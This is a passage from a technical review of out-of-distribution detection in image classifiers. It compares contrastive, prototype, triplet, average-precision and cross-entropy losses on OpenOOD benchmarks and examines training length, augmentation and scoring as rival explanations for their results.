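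| NPOS | 89.78 / 94.07 | 78.35 / 82.29 | 79.40 / 94.49 | – |
| CSI | 89.51 / 92.00 | 71.45 / 66.31 | – | – |
| ARPL | 87.44 / 89.31 | 74.94 / 73.69 | 82.02 / 89.23 | 76.30 / 85.50 |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 / 96.74 | 78.47 / 81.53 | 82.66 / 93.04 | 74.62 / 91.54 |
| RotPred | 92.68 / 96.62 | 76.43 / 88.40 | 81.59 / 92.56 | 76.52 / 90.00 |

*Near-OOD / far-OOD AUROC in per cent, from Zhang and colleagues.*

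NPOS generates artificial unfamiliar examples during training. It builds on an earlier method, VOS, but drops the assumption that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Instead, it uses nearest-neighbour distances to describe where the training features lie. Like CIDER, it trains the network without a final linear classifier.

On near-OOD images, NPOS trails cross-entropy with kNN by 0.9 to 2.2 points on all three datasets for which it has results. On far-OOD images, it is 1.1 points ahead on CIFAR-10, level on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 points ahead on ImageNet-200. Its 94.49% on ImageNet-200 is the highest far-OOD result in the benchmark's main comparison, above every post-hoc method. This result is the benchmark's strongest evidence for special training on a larger dataset, although the artificial examples may explain it.

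CSI, a contrastive method, is a poor test of whether tight class clusters help. Its self-supervised form learns by comparing images without using their labels, so no term in its loss pulls images of the same class together. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD*, ran CSI in this form. In the later version, CSI reached only 61.60% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 77.25% for cross-entropy, and its AUROC was far below that of cross-entropy with MSP. Because the accuracy gap is so large, the result is little evidence about supervised contrastive losses such as SupCon.

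ARPL was worse at OOD detection than cross-entropy with MSP on three of the four datasets and about 0.3 points better on ImageNet-1K. It was also less accurate on all four. The largest difference was on CIFAR-100, where ARPL scored 6.6 points lower on accuracy and 5.3 points lower on near-OOD detection. This agrees with Vaze and colleagues' finding that ARPL has no general advantage over well-trained cross-entropy, but ARPL's low accuracy suggests that it may not have been well trained here.

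### LogitNorm: cross-entropy without the length

Among training methods that don't use real outlier images, RotPred and LogitNorm perform best on CIFAR-10, and neither has an explicit clustering term. RotPred adds a second output that predicts how far an image has been rotated, while LogitNorm modifies the cross-entropy loss.

Wei and colleagues proposed LogitNorm in 2022 to make networks less overconfident. LogitNorm stops a network from lowering the loss simply by making the logits larger, because it divides them by the length of the logit vector before applying the softmax:

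$$L_{\mathrm{LogitNorm}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(f_y(x) / (\tau \lVert f(x) \rVert_2)\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp\big(f_j(x) / (\tau \lVert f(x) \rVert_2)\big)}$$

Here $\tau$ is a temperature, as in SupCon. If the logits are 2 for the correct class and 0 for the only other class, doubling them sharply lowers the ordinary cross-entropy loss. LogitNorm scales the logits to 1 and 0 either way, so its loss stays at 0.13 when $\tau = 0.5$.

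LogitNorm places the logits on a sphere but does not constrain the length of the features. It is still related to the hyperspherical losses because it pulls each class towards a single direction in logit space, though it does so without a separate clustering term or a contrastive comparison between images. In the best direction for each class, the correct logit is high and all the others are equally low. The best directions for any two of the $K$ classes have a cosine of $-1/(K-1)$, the same spacing that DHE gives its fixed prototypes.

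LogitNorm beat CIDER in seven of the eight comparisons in the table. CIDER was ahead only on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, by 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm also had a higher AUROC than cross-entropy with kNN, by 1.7 points on near-OOD images and 3.8 points on far-OOD images. These differences are large compared with the variation between runs. LogitNorm's accuracy was slightly lower, at 94.30% compared with 95.06%.

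Compared with cross-entropy under MSP, LogitNorm improved far-OOD detection on all four datasets, by 2.9 to 6.3 points. It improved near-OOD detection only on CIFAR-10, by 4.3 points, and worsened it by 0.7 to 1.8 points on the other three. Testing only on CIFAR-10, or only on far-OOD images, would have made LogitNorm look like a general improvement.

LogitNorm also complicates the idea that detection depends on familiar images having longer feature vectors. It ignores the length of the logit vector in both training and testing, so its success on CIFAR-10 must come from the vector's direction.

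In *GEODE*, Abrahao (2026) later used the benchmark's code to train LogitNorm three times on CIFAR-10 and got lower near-OOD AUROCs than the original 92.33%: 89.74% with MSP and 91.04% with the energy score. Abrahao argues that LogitNorm gets worse with longer training, which would mean that its lead depends partly on when training stops. However, it is unclear how long the baselines trained, because the paper's results table lists 200 epochs while the text describes the benchmark's default of 100. The cross-entropy results in that table match Zhang and colleagues' 100-epoch figures to the second decimal under MSP, energy and kNN.

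### ASH and the ranking on ImageNet-1K

On ImageNet-1K, the best method in the main comparison is ASH, a post-hoc method that uses no special training. ASH sets most of the activations (the values inside the network) in a late layer to zero and simplifies the rest. For example, if eight activations are 6, 5, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, one version of ASH would set the two largest to 8 and the others to zero, which keeps the total at 16. The last layer then produces logits from these simplified values, and the detection score is calculated from those logits.

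On the cross-entropy ResNet-50, ASH reached an AUROC of 78.17% on near-OOD images and 95.74% on far-OOD images. CIDER scored 9.2 points lower on near-OOD and 3.6 points lower on far-OOD. Among the seven special training methods with ImageNet-1K results, CIDER had the highest far-OOD AUROC and the lowest near-OOD AUROC. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training methods are strongest on small datasets, while post-hoc methods on a cross-entropy network work better at large scale.

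ASH's lead over CIDER doesn't show that cross-entropy produces better features, because the two methods use different scores. The lead also reflects selection, because ASH is the best of 19 post-hoc methods on this dataset, and we know that only from the test results. A user who chose ASH for its ImageNet result and applied it to a small CIFAR-10 network would get a near-OOD AUROC of 75.27%, almost 13 points below MSP's.

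In this comparison, changing the score affected AUROC more than changing the training loss. Replacing kNN with ASH on the cross-entropy network raised AUROC by 7.1 points on near-OOD images and 5.6 on far-OOD images. Replacing cross-entropy with CIDER, with a distance-based score for both, changed each result by about two points. Someone who already has a trained ImageNet classifier would therefore gain more from trying other scores than from retraining it with CIDER.

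### Were the contrastive methods under-trained?

Supporters of contrastive losses could object that the benchmark didn't train models with these losses for long enough. Ming and colleagues trained CIDER for 500 epochs, five times the benchmark's default. Zhang and colleagues say they used official settings whenever possible, but they refer readers to the online training scripts instead of stating in the paper how many epochs they used for CIDER. They also suggest that special training methods may need larger networks or longer training to do well on ImageNet.

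The argument is strongest for ImageNet-1K. According to the project's code page, OpenOOD (2022), the benchmark team trained the CIDER network for this dataset itself. Under the protocol, the team probably started from the finished cross-entropy network and fine-tuned it with CIDER for 30 epochs at a low learning rate. If so, the CIDER training may have been too short to rearrange a thousand classes. However, Ming and colleagues reported good results from their own ImageNet-100 experiment after only ten epochs of fine-tuning.

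ARPL's results are some evidence that the benchmark's training didn't suit every method. ARPL+CS was as accurate as cross-entropy in Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, but ARPL was 6.6 points less accurate than cross-entropy in the benchmark, which used the same kind of network. The two versions of ARPL may differ, but a gap this large suggests a problem with the training recipe rather than a basic weakness of the loss.

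CIDER's accuracy would allow the same check, but the benchmark doesn't report it. Zhang and colleagues explain that CIDER and NPOS train the network without a final linear classifier, and that the official code doesn't include the exact procedure for measuring accuracy. Fitting a linear classifier to the frozen features, as Khosla and colleagues did for SupCon, would still give a figure. If CIDER's accuracy on CIFAR-100 were far below 77%, poor training would be a likely reason for its poor detection, but the loss itself would be a more likely cause if accuracy were close to 77%.

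Several facts count against under-training as the full explanation. CIDER did well on CIFAR-10, so the code evidently works. Yiyou Sun co-wrote both the CIDER paper and the benchmark, which makes a basic misunderstanding of the method less likely. NPOS, like CIDER, trains without a linear classifier, yet its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 was more than five points higher, so the benchmark is suitable for at least one method of this kind.

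On CIFAR-100, CIDER's deficit in the benchmark is much larger on near-OOD images than on far-OOD ones, which fits the concern that tight clusters discard the details that distinguish a similar unknown class. PID showed a similar pattern, doing poorly on unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 despite 500 epochs of training.

Longer training might still narrow the gap on CIFAR-100, but it would have to add seven points to CIDER's near-OOD AUROC to match cross-entropy with kNN, which also had only 100 epochs of training. Poor tuning is harder to rule out, because CIDER's official CIFAR-100 settings come from experiments with a ResNet-34, and the best settings for a ResNet-18 may differ.

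### Results from 2025 and 2026

The benchmark's 2023 figures remain a common reference. The front page of its public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), lists the June 2023 launch as its latest news. Researchers still copy baselines from it, as *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) does when comparing post-hoc methods. This makes papers easier to compare, but a method published in 2026 can still be measured against a baseline trained for 100 epochs in 2023.

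Some newer papers claim better results than all earlier methods that train without real outlier images. *BootOOD* (2025) claims such results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, with the largest gains on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. Its title describes training on synthetic samples, so its results don't isolate the effect of a cluster-tightening loss.

Abrahao's own method, GEODE, also relies on artificial examples. It shuffles each feature's values separately across a batch of images, so that each artificial example combines values from many images. An extra loss term trains the network to give these examples short feature vectors, with slightly longer ones allowed near the class centres. On CIFAR-10, GEODE raised near-OOD AUROC from 87.58% to 92.30% with the energy score, but lowered it from 90.64% to 89.04% with kNN.

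Abrahao also scored CIDER with MSP on CIFAR-10 and got a near-OOD AUROC of only 78.35%, about twelve points below the benchmark's figure for CIDER. MSP needs class probabilities, which CIDER training doesn't itself provide. The low result is therefore no reason to reject CIDER, but it does mean that CIDER's features work well only with a suitable score.

The CIFAR-100 results in the same paper show why the baseline's training length matters. Abrahao trained GEODE for 400 epochs and, unusually, trained cross-entropy for just as long. With MSP, GEODE's near-OOD AUROC was 81.85%, 1.6 points above the benchmark's 100-epoch cross-entropy network. The 400-epoch cross-entropy network reached 81.69%, so about nine tenths of that apparent gain came from longer training. With kNN, GEODE's advantage over the 400-epoch cross-entropy network was 0.06 points.

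## A 2026 comparison of four losses on one network

In the OpenOOD benchmark, many special training methods used their own training recipes, so the loss was rarely the only difference between them and cross-entropy. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, avoided much of this problem by training the same ResNet-18 with four losses for the same number of epochs. They used three of the benchmark's training datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Cross-entropy gave the most consistent results, although two of the other losses beat it on CIFAR-10.

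The alternatives were prototype, triplet and average-precision loss. Prototype and triplet loss pull images of the same class together. Average-precision loss has no such pull and depends only on how the network ranks images.

### Prototype loss and its centre term

Prototype loss replaces the logits with distances. The network turns an image into a feature vector $f(x)$, and each class $k$ has a prototype $m_k$ in the same space. Let $D_k = \lVert f(x) - m_k \rVert_2^2$ be the squared distance between them. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

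$$L_{\mathrm{proto}} = -\log \frac{\exp(-\tau D_y)}{\sum_{k=1}^{C} \exp(-\tau D_k)} + \lambda D_y$$

The first part rewards the network for placing the image closer to the correct prototype than to the others. The second part, the centre term, penalises any distance from the correct prototype, however well the network classifies the image. In this loss $\tau$ multiplies the distances, so a larger value makes the softmax more sensitive to them, whereas in SupCon a larger value makes it less sensitive.

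Suppose the cat prototype is $(4, 0)$, the dog prototype is $(0, 4)$, and a cat picture has features $(4, 1)$. The squared distances are 1 and 25. With $\tau = 0.1$, the cat probability is 0.92 and the first part of the loss is 0.087. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the centre term adds 0.01.

Only the centre term in prototype loss explicitly tightens clusters. Without it, prototype loss is cross-entropy with weights $2\tau m_k$ and bias $-\tau \lVert m_k \rVert_2^2$ for class $k$, by the same algebra as for ARPL.

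Genç and colleagues used GCPL, the version that had done about as well as cross-entropy in Chen and colleagues' ARPL experiments.

### Triplet and average-precision loss

Triplet loss compares three images at a time: an anchor $a$, a positive $p$ from the same class and a negative $n$ from another class. If $D$ is the squared distance between two feature vectors, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{triplet}} = \max\big(0,\; D(a, p) - D(a, n) + \alpha\big), \qquad \alpha = 1$$

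With a margin $\alpha$ of 1, the loss is 0.7 when the anchor is a dog, another dog is at a squared distance of 0.5 and a cat is at 0.8. Once the cat's squared distance reaches 1.5, the loss is zero and the triplet stops affecting the network. Triplet loss therefore tightens a class only until the margin separates it from its neighbours, whereas the centre term keeps pulling examples towards their class centre even after that.

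The choice of triplets matters because easy ones have zero loss. Genç and colleagues picked negatives at random on CIFAR-10. On the other two datasets they used "semi-hard" negatives, which are further from the anchor than the positive is but still within the margin.

Average-precision loss treats each class as a separate ranking problem. For the dog class, it ranks all the images in a batch by their dog score and asks whether the dogs come first. With $P$ as the set of dogs, the loss is

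$$L_{\mathrm{AP}} = 1 - \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{i \in P} \frac{\mathrm{rank}_{\mathrm{pos}}(i)}{\mathrm{rank}(i)}$$

Here $\mathrm{rank}(i)$ is the position of dog $i$ among all the images, and $\mathrm{rank}_{\mathrm{pos}}(i)$ is its position among the dogs alone. If the order is dog, cat, dog, ship, cat, the fractions for the two dogs are 1/1 and 2/3. Their average is 0.83, so the loss is 0.17. Swapping the first cat with the second dog would reduce the loss to zero. The total loss is the sum over all classes.

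Ranks change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient. Genç and colleagues follow earlier ranking losses in replacing the missing gradient with an update based on the ranking errors. Like AUROC, the loss depends only on order, but it orders known classes against one another and is computed without any unfamiliar images.

### Training, tuning and testing

All the networks trained for 100 epochs on the CIFAR datasets and 90 on ImageNet-200, with the same optimiser, batch sizes and cosine schedule. Genç and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each loss. They also tuned the number of features for prototype and triplet loss, and $\lambda$ and $\tau$ for prototype loss. In each case they kept the setting with the highest accuracy on validation images of known classes.

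The detection scores differed between losses. Triplet loss used the distance to the nearest training image, which is a kNN score with $k = 1$. Average-precision loss used the entropy of the softmax probabilities:

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c(x) \log p_c(x)$$

Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it, so a high value suggests that an image is unfamiliar. For cross-entropy and prototype loss, Genç and colleagues chose between entropy and MSP using the benchmark's validation images, which include unfamiliar ones. They chose entropy for cross-entropy on all three datasets. For prototype loss, they chose entropy on CIFAR-10 and MSP on the other two.

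They trained each combination of loss and dataset five times and compared the averages with Welch's t-test, which allows the two losses' results to vary by different amounts between runs. The test statistic $t$ is the difference between the averages divided by its standard error, as in the CIDER comparison, which used three runs. With five runs per loss, a difference is significant at the usual 5% level if $|t|$ exceeds about 2.3 to 2.8, depending on how unequal the standard deviations are.

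### Results on the three datasets

| Training data | Loss | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 94.95 ± 0.25 | 88.23 ± 0.42 | 90.98 ± 0.47 |
| | Prototype | 95.06 ± 0.14 | 87.87 ± 0.37 | 91.28 ± 0.51 |
| | Triplet | 93.56 ± 0.18 | 88.85 ± 0.20 | 92.25 ± 0.58 |
| | Average precision | 94.93 ± 0.20 | 88.80 ± 0.19 | 92.34 ± 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.10 ± 0.28 | 80.94 ± 0.24 | 80.46 ± 0.75 |
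| | Prototype | 78.18 ± 0.54 | 79.95 ± 0.33 | 79.85 ± 1.42 |
| | Triplet | 69.00 ± 0.30 | 76.95 ± 0.27 | 80.50 ± 1.05 |
| | Average precision | 77.21 ± 0.46 | 79.32 ± 0.27 | 77.68 ± 1.15 |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.66 ± 0.22 | 83.54 ± 0.19 | 91.16 ± 0.25 |
| | Prototype | 86.07 ± 0.34 | 80.78 ± 0.17 | 89.73 ± 0.23 |
| | Triplet | 68.12 ± 0.22 | 74.44 ± 0.14 | 84.70 ± 0.23 |
| | Average precision | 86.71 ± 0.30 | 82.47 ± 0.20 | 90.54 ± 0.28 |

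*Results from Genç and colleagues in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs.*

On CIFAR-10, triplet and average-precision loss beat cross-entropy by about 0.6 points on near-OOD images and 1.3 on far-OOD ones. Genç and colleagues ranked the losses by result and tested only the differences between adjacent ones. Cross-entropy came last on far-OOD images, just behind prototype loss, so they did not test it against triplet or average-precision loss there. The published figures give $t$ values against cross-entropy of 3.8 for triplet loss and 4.3 for average precision on far-OOD images, and 3.0 and 2.8 on near-OOD images. Chance would not easily produce any of these four differences.

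Those results don't carry over to the datasets with more classes. Cross-entropy had the highest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 and led both detection tests on ImageNet-200. Triplet loss led by 0.04 points on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, which is effectively a tie. Over all six detection tests, cross-entropy averaged 85.9%, average-precision loss 85.2%, prototype loss 84.9% and triplet loss 82.9%.

Prototype loss and cross-entropy give the cleanest comparison, because both turn their outputs into class probabilities and the detection score for each was chosen from the same two options. The two losses were statistically tied on CIFAR-10 and on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. Prototype loss was clearly worse in the other three tests, by 1.0 to 2.8 points. On CIFAR-100 it had the highest accuracy of the four losses but detected near-OOD images less well than cross-entropy.

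Triplet loss is harder to judge because it produced much weaker classifiers on datasets with more classes. On ImageNet-200, its accuracy was 18.5 points below cross-entropy's. Genç and colleagues suggest that informative triplets are harder to form with many classes. If so, the low AUROC is better evidence that triplet loss is hard to train than that tight clusters harm detection.

### A small weight on the centre term

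Genç and colleagues tuned the centre term's weight $\lambda$ for accuracy and selected 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and 0.001 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, which gives only weak tightening. This suggests that the experiment provides little evidence about strong tightening, though they don't draw that conclusion. A network with a much larger $\lambda$ might detect unfamiliar images better but classify slightly worse, so it would not have been selected. The paper lists the selected weights but not the range searched.

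Training moves the features along the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest, and the gradient's length measures how strongly each part of the loss moves them. For the cat picture from the earlier example, the gradient of the classification part has length 0.094. The gradient of the centre term has length 0.02 when $\lambda$ is 0.01 and 0.002 when $\lambda$ is 0.001, about a fifth and a fiftieth as long. The printed formulas sum the classification part over the images but average the centre term, so the centre term would be even weaker if the code did the same.

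However, a small weight doesn't guarantee loose clusters. Suppose training moves the prototypes to $(8, 0)$ and $(0, 8)$, with the cat picture at $(8, 1)$. The network now gives "cat" a probability of almost 1, and the pull of the classification part drops to about 0.00003. The pull of the centre term is still 0.002 or more, because the picture is as far from its prototype as before. Late in training, even a weak centre term could therefore determine how tight the clusters become. Genç and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions but did not measure how tight the clusters were, so it is unclear how much the term tightened them.

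On ImageNet-200, prototype loss used $\lambda = 0.001$, which makes it nearly a rewritten cross-entropy, yet its near-OOD AUROC was 2.8 points lower than cross-entropy's. The centre term may have had a larger effect than expected from its small weight. The network's shape could also explain the gap, because the prototype version passes its features through a layer with only 128 outputs, while cross-entropy classifies directly from the 512 features of a standard ResNet-18.

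*Variance & Greediness* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of image retrieval, used a much stronger centre term. It compared seven losses that shape distances between images, including SupCon and centre contrastive loss with a centre weight of 10. The researchers kept a pretrained vision transformer frozen and trained only a small network on top. On a dataset of 196 car models, the average cosine distance between an image and its class centre was 0.008 with centre contrastive loss and 0.363 with SupCon. The tighter clusters made the nearest neighbour less reliable, and it belonged to the correct class for only 12.0% of test images, compared with 42.9% for SupCon.

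The distance between different car classes also shrank, from 0.909 with SupCon to 0.222, so the loss compressed the whole feature space as well as each class. Centre contrastive loss did worse than SupCon on four of the five datasets and better on TinyImageNet. Zeng and colleagues warn that such extreme tightness often comes from a mismatch in how the loss measures or scales distances. They tested neither cross-entropy nor unfamiliar images, and weights in different losses aren't directly comparable. Still, the car result fits the concern that strong tightening can erase differences between similar classes.

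### Scores that differ between losses

Genç and colleagues state that their results compare pairs of losses and scores, because each loss was paired with a score that suits its outputs. They argue that using one detector for all four losses would require extra assumptions, such as a way to turn distances into probabilities. Comparing pairs is reasonable for someone choosing a complete system, but it doesn't show whether triplet loss did best on CIFAR-10 because of its features or because of its nearest-neighbour score.

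Zhang and colleagues' benchmark results suggest that cross-entropy would probably have beaten both losses that outperformed it on CIFAR-10 if Genç and colleagues had included kNN among its scores. On that dataset, Zhang and colleagues' cross-entropy ResNet-18 with kNN beat both triplet and average-precision loss, by about 1.8 points on near-OOD images and 0.6 to 0.7 on far-OOD ones. Cross-entropy with kNN also beat triplet loss in the four tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. The figures come from separate training runs, and Zhang and colleagues tuned $k$, while triplet loss used only the closest image. However, the cross-entropy networks in the two papers are very similar, with accuracies at most 0.3 points apart on each dataset.

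The choice of score may also have hurt prototype loss's results. Its class probabilities depend only on the differences between distances, so they can be high for an image that is far from every prototype. With prototypes at $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, an unfamiliar image at $(20, 0)$ lies 16 units from the nearest prototype, but the network assigns it a cat probability above 99.9%. Its MSP would be higher than that of the real cat picture at $(4, 1)$, so it would be accepted as familiar. A score based on the distance itself would reject it. An image halfway between the prototypes gets 50% for each class, so MSP and entropy work only for unfamiliar images that fall between the known classes. The comparison did not test prototype loss with kNN, which would be more favourable to tight clusters.

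A distance score can also detect unfamiliar images well when the classifier is weak. Across the ResNet-50s in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, MSP separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an average AUROC of 90.7%. When the familiar images were misclassified, the average dropped to 67.7%. With kNN, a distance score, it dropped only from 89.1% to 84.0%. This may be why triplet loss could match cross-entropy on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100 while misclassifying almost a third of the familiar images.

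### Comparisons that include SupCon

Genç and colleagues left SupCon and CIDER out of the four-loss comparison because they wanted to avoid losses that need special augmentation, large batches or extra regularisation. This makes the experiment tidier but excludes the losses with the largest reported gains.

*Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a design that would help fill this gap. It trains two otherwise identical ResNets for 500 epochs, one with SupCon and one with cross-entropy, with CIFAR-100 as the main training dataset. This removes the difference in training length that complicated Sun and colleagues' comparison. But the paper includes the cross-entropy network to show that its own detection score works with either kind of training. That network uses the same batch size of 2,000 and learning rate of 0.5 as the SupCon network, while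 Genç and colleagues' tuning selected a rate of 0.08 for cross-entropy with batches of 128. Larger batches usually allow higher rates, but the same settings may not suit both losses equally well.

SupCon has beaten cross-entropy in a more specialised task. *Beyond Deepfake vs Real* (2025) uses it in the first stage of a system that detects manipulated faces, including kinds of manipulation absent from training. In a comparison of training methods for that stage, SupCon detected the unknown kinds better than cross-entropy, whose AUROC ranged from 55.6% to 67.9%. Unknown face manipulations resemble near-OOD images more than far-OOD ones, so this result is evidence against a general rule that tight clusters fail on inputs similar to the training data. However, the paper proposes the SupCon-based system itself, and its cross-entropy baseline is not far above chance.

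*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studied classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as medical scans. On images of entirely different kinds, a SupCon ResNet trained from scratch and scored with kNN had an FPR95 of 32.9%, while a cross-entropy ResNet that started from ImageNet pretraining had 38.9%. Both the loss and the starting point differ, so the six-point gap can't be attributed to either one. A frozen pretrained network scored with kNN, with no further training, reached 0.9% on the same task but did badly on new classes of the same kind of image, with an FPR95 of 79.7%. Yang, Kar and colleagues argue that any supervised loss, including SupCon, tends to discard information that doesn't help tell the known classes apart.

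Which loss does well may also depend on the amount of data. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026), which proposes a loss for learning from limited data, found that SupCon did worse than all the other methods on three datasets, and attributes this to too few images per class for contrastive training. The best loss could therefore differ between face manipulation datasets and small medical collections, even with the same network and score.

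Newer hyperspherical methods also need repeated runs like those of Genç and colleagues. *Early High-Frequency Injection for Geometry-Sensitive OOD Detection* (2026) retrained PALM three times on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-34. PALM gives each class several prototypes on the sphere. Across the three runs, AUROC averaged 93.02% (standard deviation 1.08) and FPR95 averaged 31.34% (standard deviation 3.88). The paper calls this variation small, but a single-run improvement of three or four points in FPR95 would be hard to distinguish from it.

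Even a perfectly matched comparison on one network would leave some doubt about which score to use. *One Model, Many Behaviors* broke down the variation in AUROC across its networks, scores and groups of unfamiliar images by cause. The group of unfamiliar images accounted for 34%, and the combination of training method and score came next at 21%, far more than either contributed alone. Several of the networks use contrastive training with a classifier fitted afterwards, but most differ in augmentation or other parts of the training recipe. If losses behave similarly, a full test would have to pair every loss with every score.

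## Training length, augmentation and tuning as rival explanations

Contrastive networks have usually trained for longer than the cross-entropy networks they beat, often with stronger augmentation and with settings that their designers had tuned. Any of these differences could produce a gain that looks like an effect of the loss. If $A$ is a network's AUROC, the usual comparison between SupCon with a long recipe and cross-entropy with a short one has two parts:

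$$A_{\mathrm{SupCon}}^{\mathrm{long}} - A_{\mathrm{CE}}^{\mathrm{short}} = \big(A_{\mathrm{SupCon}}^{\mathrm{long}} - A_{\mathrm{CE}}^{\mathrm{long}}\big) + \big(A_{\mathrm{CE}}^{\mathrm{long}} - A_{\mathrm{CE}}^{\mathrm{short}}\big)$$

The first bracket is the effect of the loss under the long recipe, and the second is the effect of the recipe on cross-entropy. Separating them requires training one more network with cross-entropy under the long recipe. The same reasoning applies to augmentation and tuning.

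### Counting the training

A contrastive epoch uses every image twice, so 500 epochs process each image 1,000 times, compared with 100 times for a baseline trained for 100 epochs with one view per image. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the totals are 50 million passes and 5 million.

Batch size matters too, because the network updates its weights once per batch. The number of updates is the number of epochs times the number of training images, divided by the batch size.

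| Training on CIFAR-10 | Epochs | Views | Passes per image | Batch size | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon, Sun and colleagues | 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1,024 | about 24,400 |
| CIDER, Ming and colleagues | 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 512 | about 48,800 |
| Cross-entropy, OpenOOD v1.5 default | 100 | 1 | 100 | 128 | about 39,100 |

*The cross-entropy row assumes one view per epoch, as is usual.*

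SupCon had ten times as many passes over the training data as the benchmark's cross-entropy network but fewer weight updates. Training cross-entropy for 1,000 epochs would match the passes, but at a batch size of 128 it would give cross-entropy sixteen times as many updates as SupCon. Passes are the better measure of computation, since a pass with the same network takes about the same amount under either loss. But a study that claims matched training budgets should state which quantity it matched.

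Longer cross-entropy training can improve detection enough to affect the comparison on small datasets. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues gained 9.3 points of AUROC from a longer schedule, much more than SupCon's 3.4-point lead in Sun and colleagues' kNN comparison. However, Wang and colleagues used a logit score, so the gain with kNN could be smaller.

On ImageNet, cross-entropy is less likely to have been undertrained. When Khosla and colleagues trained with cross-entropy for as many as 1,400 epochs, accuracy fell to 77.0%, compared with 77.6% for the cross-entropy ResNet-50 in their main results. With one view per epoch, 1,400 epochs give as many passes as the 700 two-view epochs that Sun and colleagues used for SupCon on ImageNet. Khosla and colleagues measured only accuracy, but *One Model, Many Behaviors* also tests detection, using two networks trained with PixMix augmentation, one for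 90 epochs and the other for 180. The longer run raised accuracy from 77.43% to 78.18% but lowered AUROC, averaged over 21 detection scores, from 88.07% to 87.29%.

*Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation* comes closest to matching training budgets, with both its SupCon and cross-entropy networks trained for 500 epochs. But SupCon still made twice as many passes over the data if cross-entropy used one view of each image per epoch. No detection test seems to both match the number of passes and tune each loss separately.

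### The same loss with different augmentation

Contrastive recipes usually come with their own augmentations. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, for example, Yang and colleagues trained a SupCon network on two altered copies of each image, using random crops of varying size and shape, flips, colour changes and greyscale conversion. They trained a cross-entropy network through OpenOOD's standard pipeline, which uses only crops and flips. A researcher who follows the usual settings for each loss can therefore change the augmentation as well as the loss without meaning to.

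Augmenting training images with colour changes and greyscale teaches a network that colour is a poor guide to the class. This could help or harm the detection of unfamiliar images, depending on how much they differ in colour from the known ones. Testing this would require training four networks, one for each combination of loss and augmentation set.

Khosla and colleagues tested how augmentation affects the accuracy comparison by retraining a cross-entropy ResNet-200 with a strong augmentation method called Stacked RandAugment. It reached 80.9% on ImageNet, which reduces SupCon's lead from 0.8 points to 0.5. They did not test whether a lead in detecting unfamiliar inputs would shrink in the same way.

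Zhang and colleagues did measure detection, but with augmentations other than the contrastive set. They compared six augmentation methods on ImageNet-1K, each with a ResNet-50.

| Augmentation | Accuracy | MSP | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.18 | 76.02 / 85.23 | 77.38 / 93.67 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| StyleAugment | 74.68 | 75.78 / 85.73 | 76.70 / 91.88 | 78.21 / 94.90 |
| RandAugment | 76.90 | 76.60 / 85.27 | 78.30 / 93.50 | 79.81 / 95.01 |
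| AugMix | 77.63 | 77.49 / 86.67 | 79.94 / 93.70 | 82.16 / 96.05 |
| DeepAugment | 76.77 | 76.67 / 86.26 | 78.43 / 92.12 | 79.14 / 93.90 |
| PixMix | 77.44 | 76.86 / 85.63 | 79.12 / 91.59 | 78.92 / 92.17 |
| RegMixup | 76.68 | 77.04 / 86.31 | 77.68 / 92.45 | 78.45 / 95.35 |

*Near-OOD / far-OOD AUROC in per cent.*

AugMix, which blends each image with altered versions of itself, raised near-OOD AUROC with ASH by 4 points, to the highest figure in the benchmark at the time. That gain is about twice CIDER's only gain over cross-entropy with kNN on this dataset. AugMix's gains with the other scores were smaller, at 2.6 points with ReAct and 1.5 with MSP.

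The other augmentations had mixed effects. With ASH, all six matched or beat standard training on near-OOD images, but five made far-OOD detection worse. On ImageNet-200, a smaller dataset with a smaller network, five of the six also lowered near-OOD AUROC with ASH, by 0.8 to 3.0 points. StyleAugment, which repaints images in other styles, also lowered near-OOD AUROC there with MSP, from 83.34% to 80.99%, and reduced accuracy from 86.37% to 83.41%.

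Zhang and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps by making networks rely less on patterns that accompany a class but aren't part of the object. A network would then be less likely to mistake an unfamiliar image containing such a pattern for a familiar one. This is plausible for AugMix, but it doesn't explain why most of the augmentations hurt near-OOD detection on ImageNet-200.

The altered images may not account for all of the AugMix gain. The benchmark used ready-made ImageNet networks where it could, and its AugMix network has exactly the same accuracy as one that *One Model, Many Behaviors* lists as trained for 180 epochs. If they are the same network, it trained for twice as long as torchvision's standard 90-epoch recipe. The original AugMix method also adds a loss term that rewards similar predictions for different altered copies of one image. That term does not pull different images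 of a class together, so AugMix still produced a large gain without a cluster-tightening loss.

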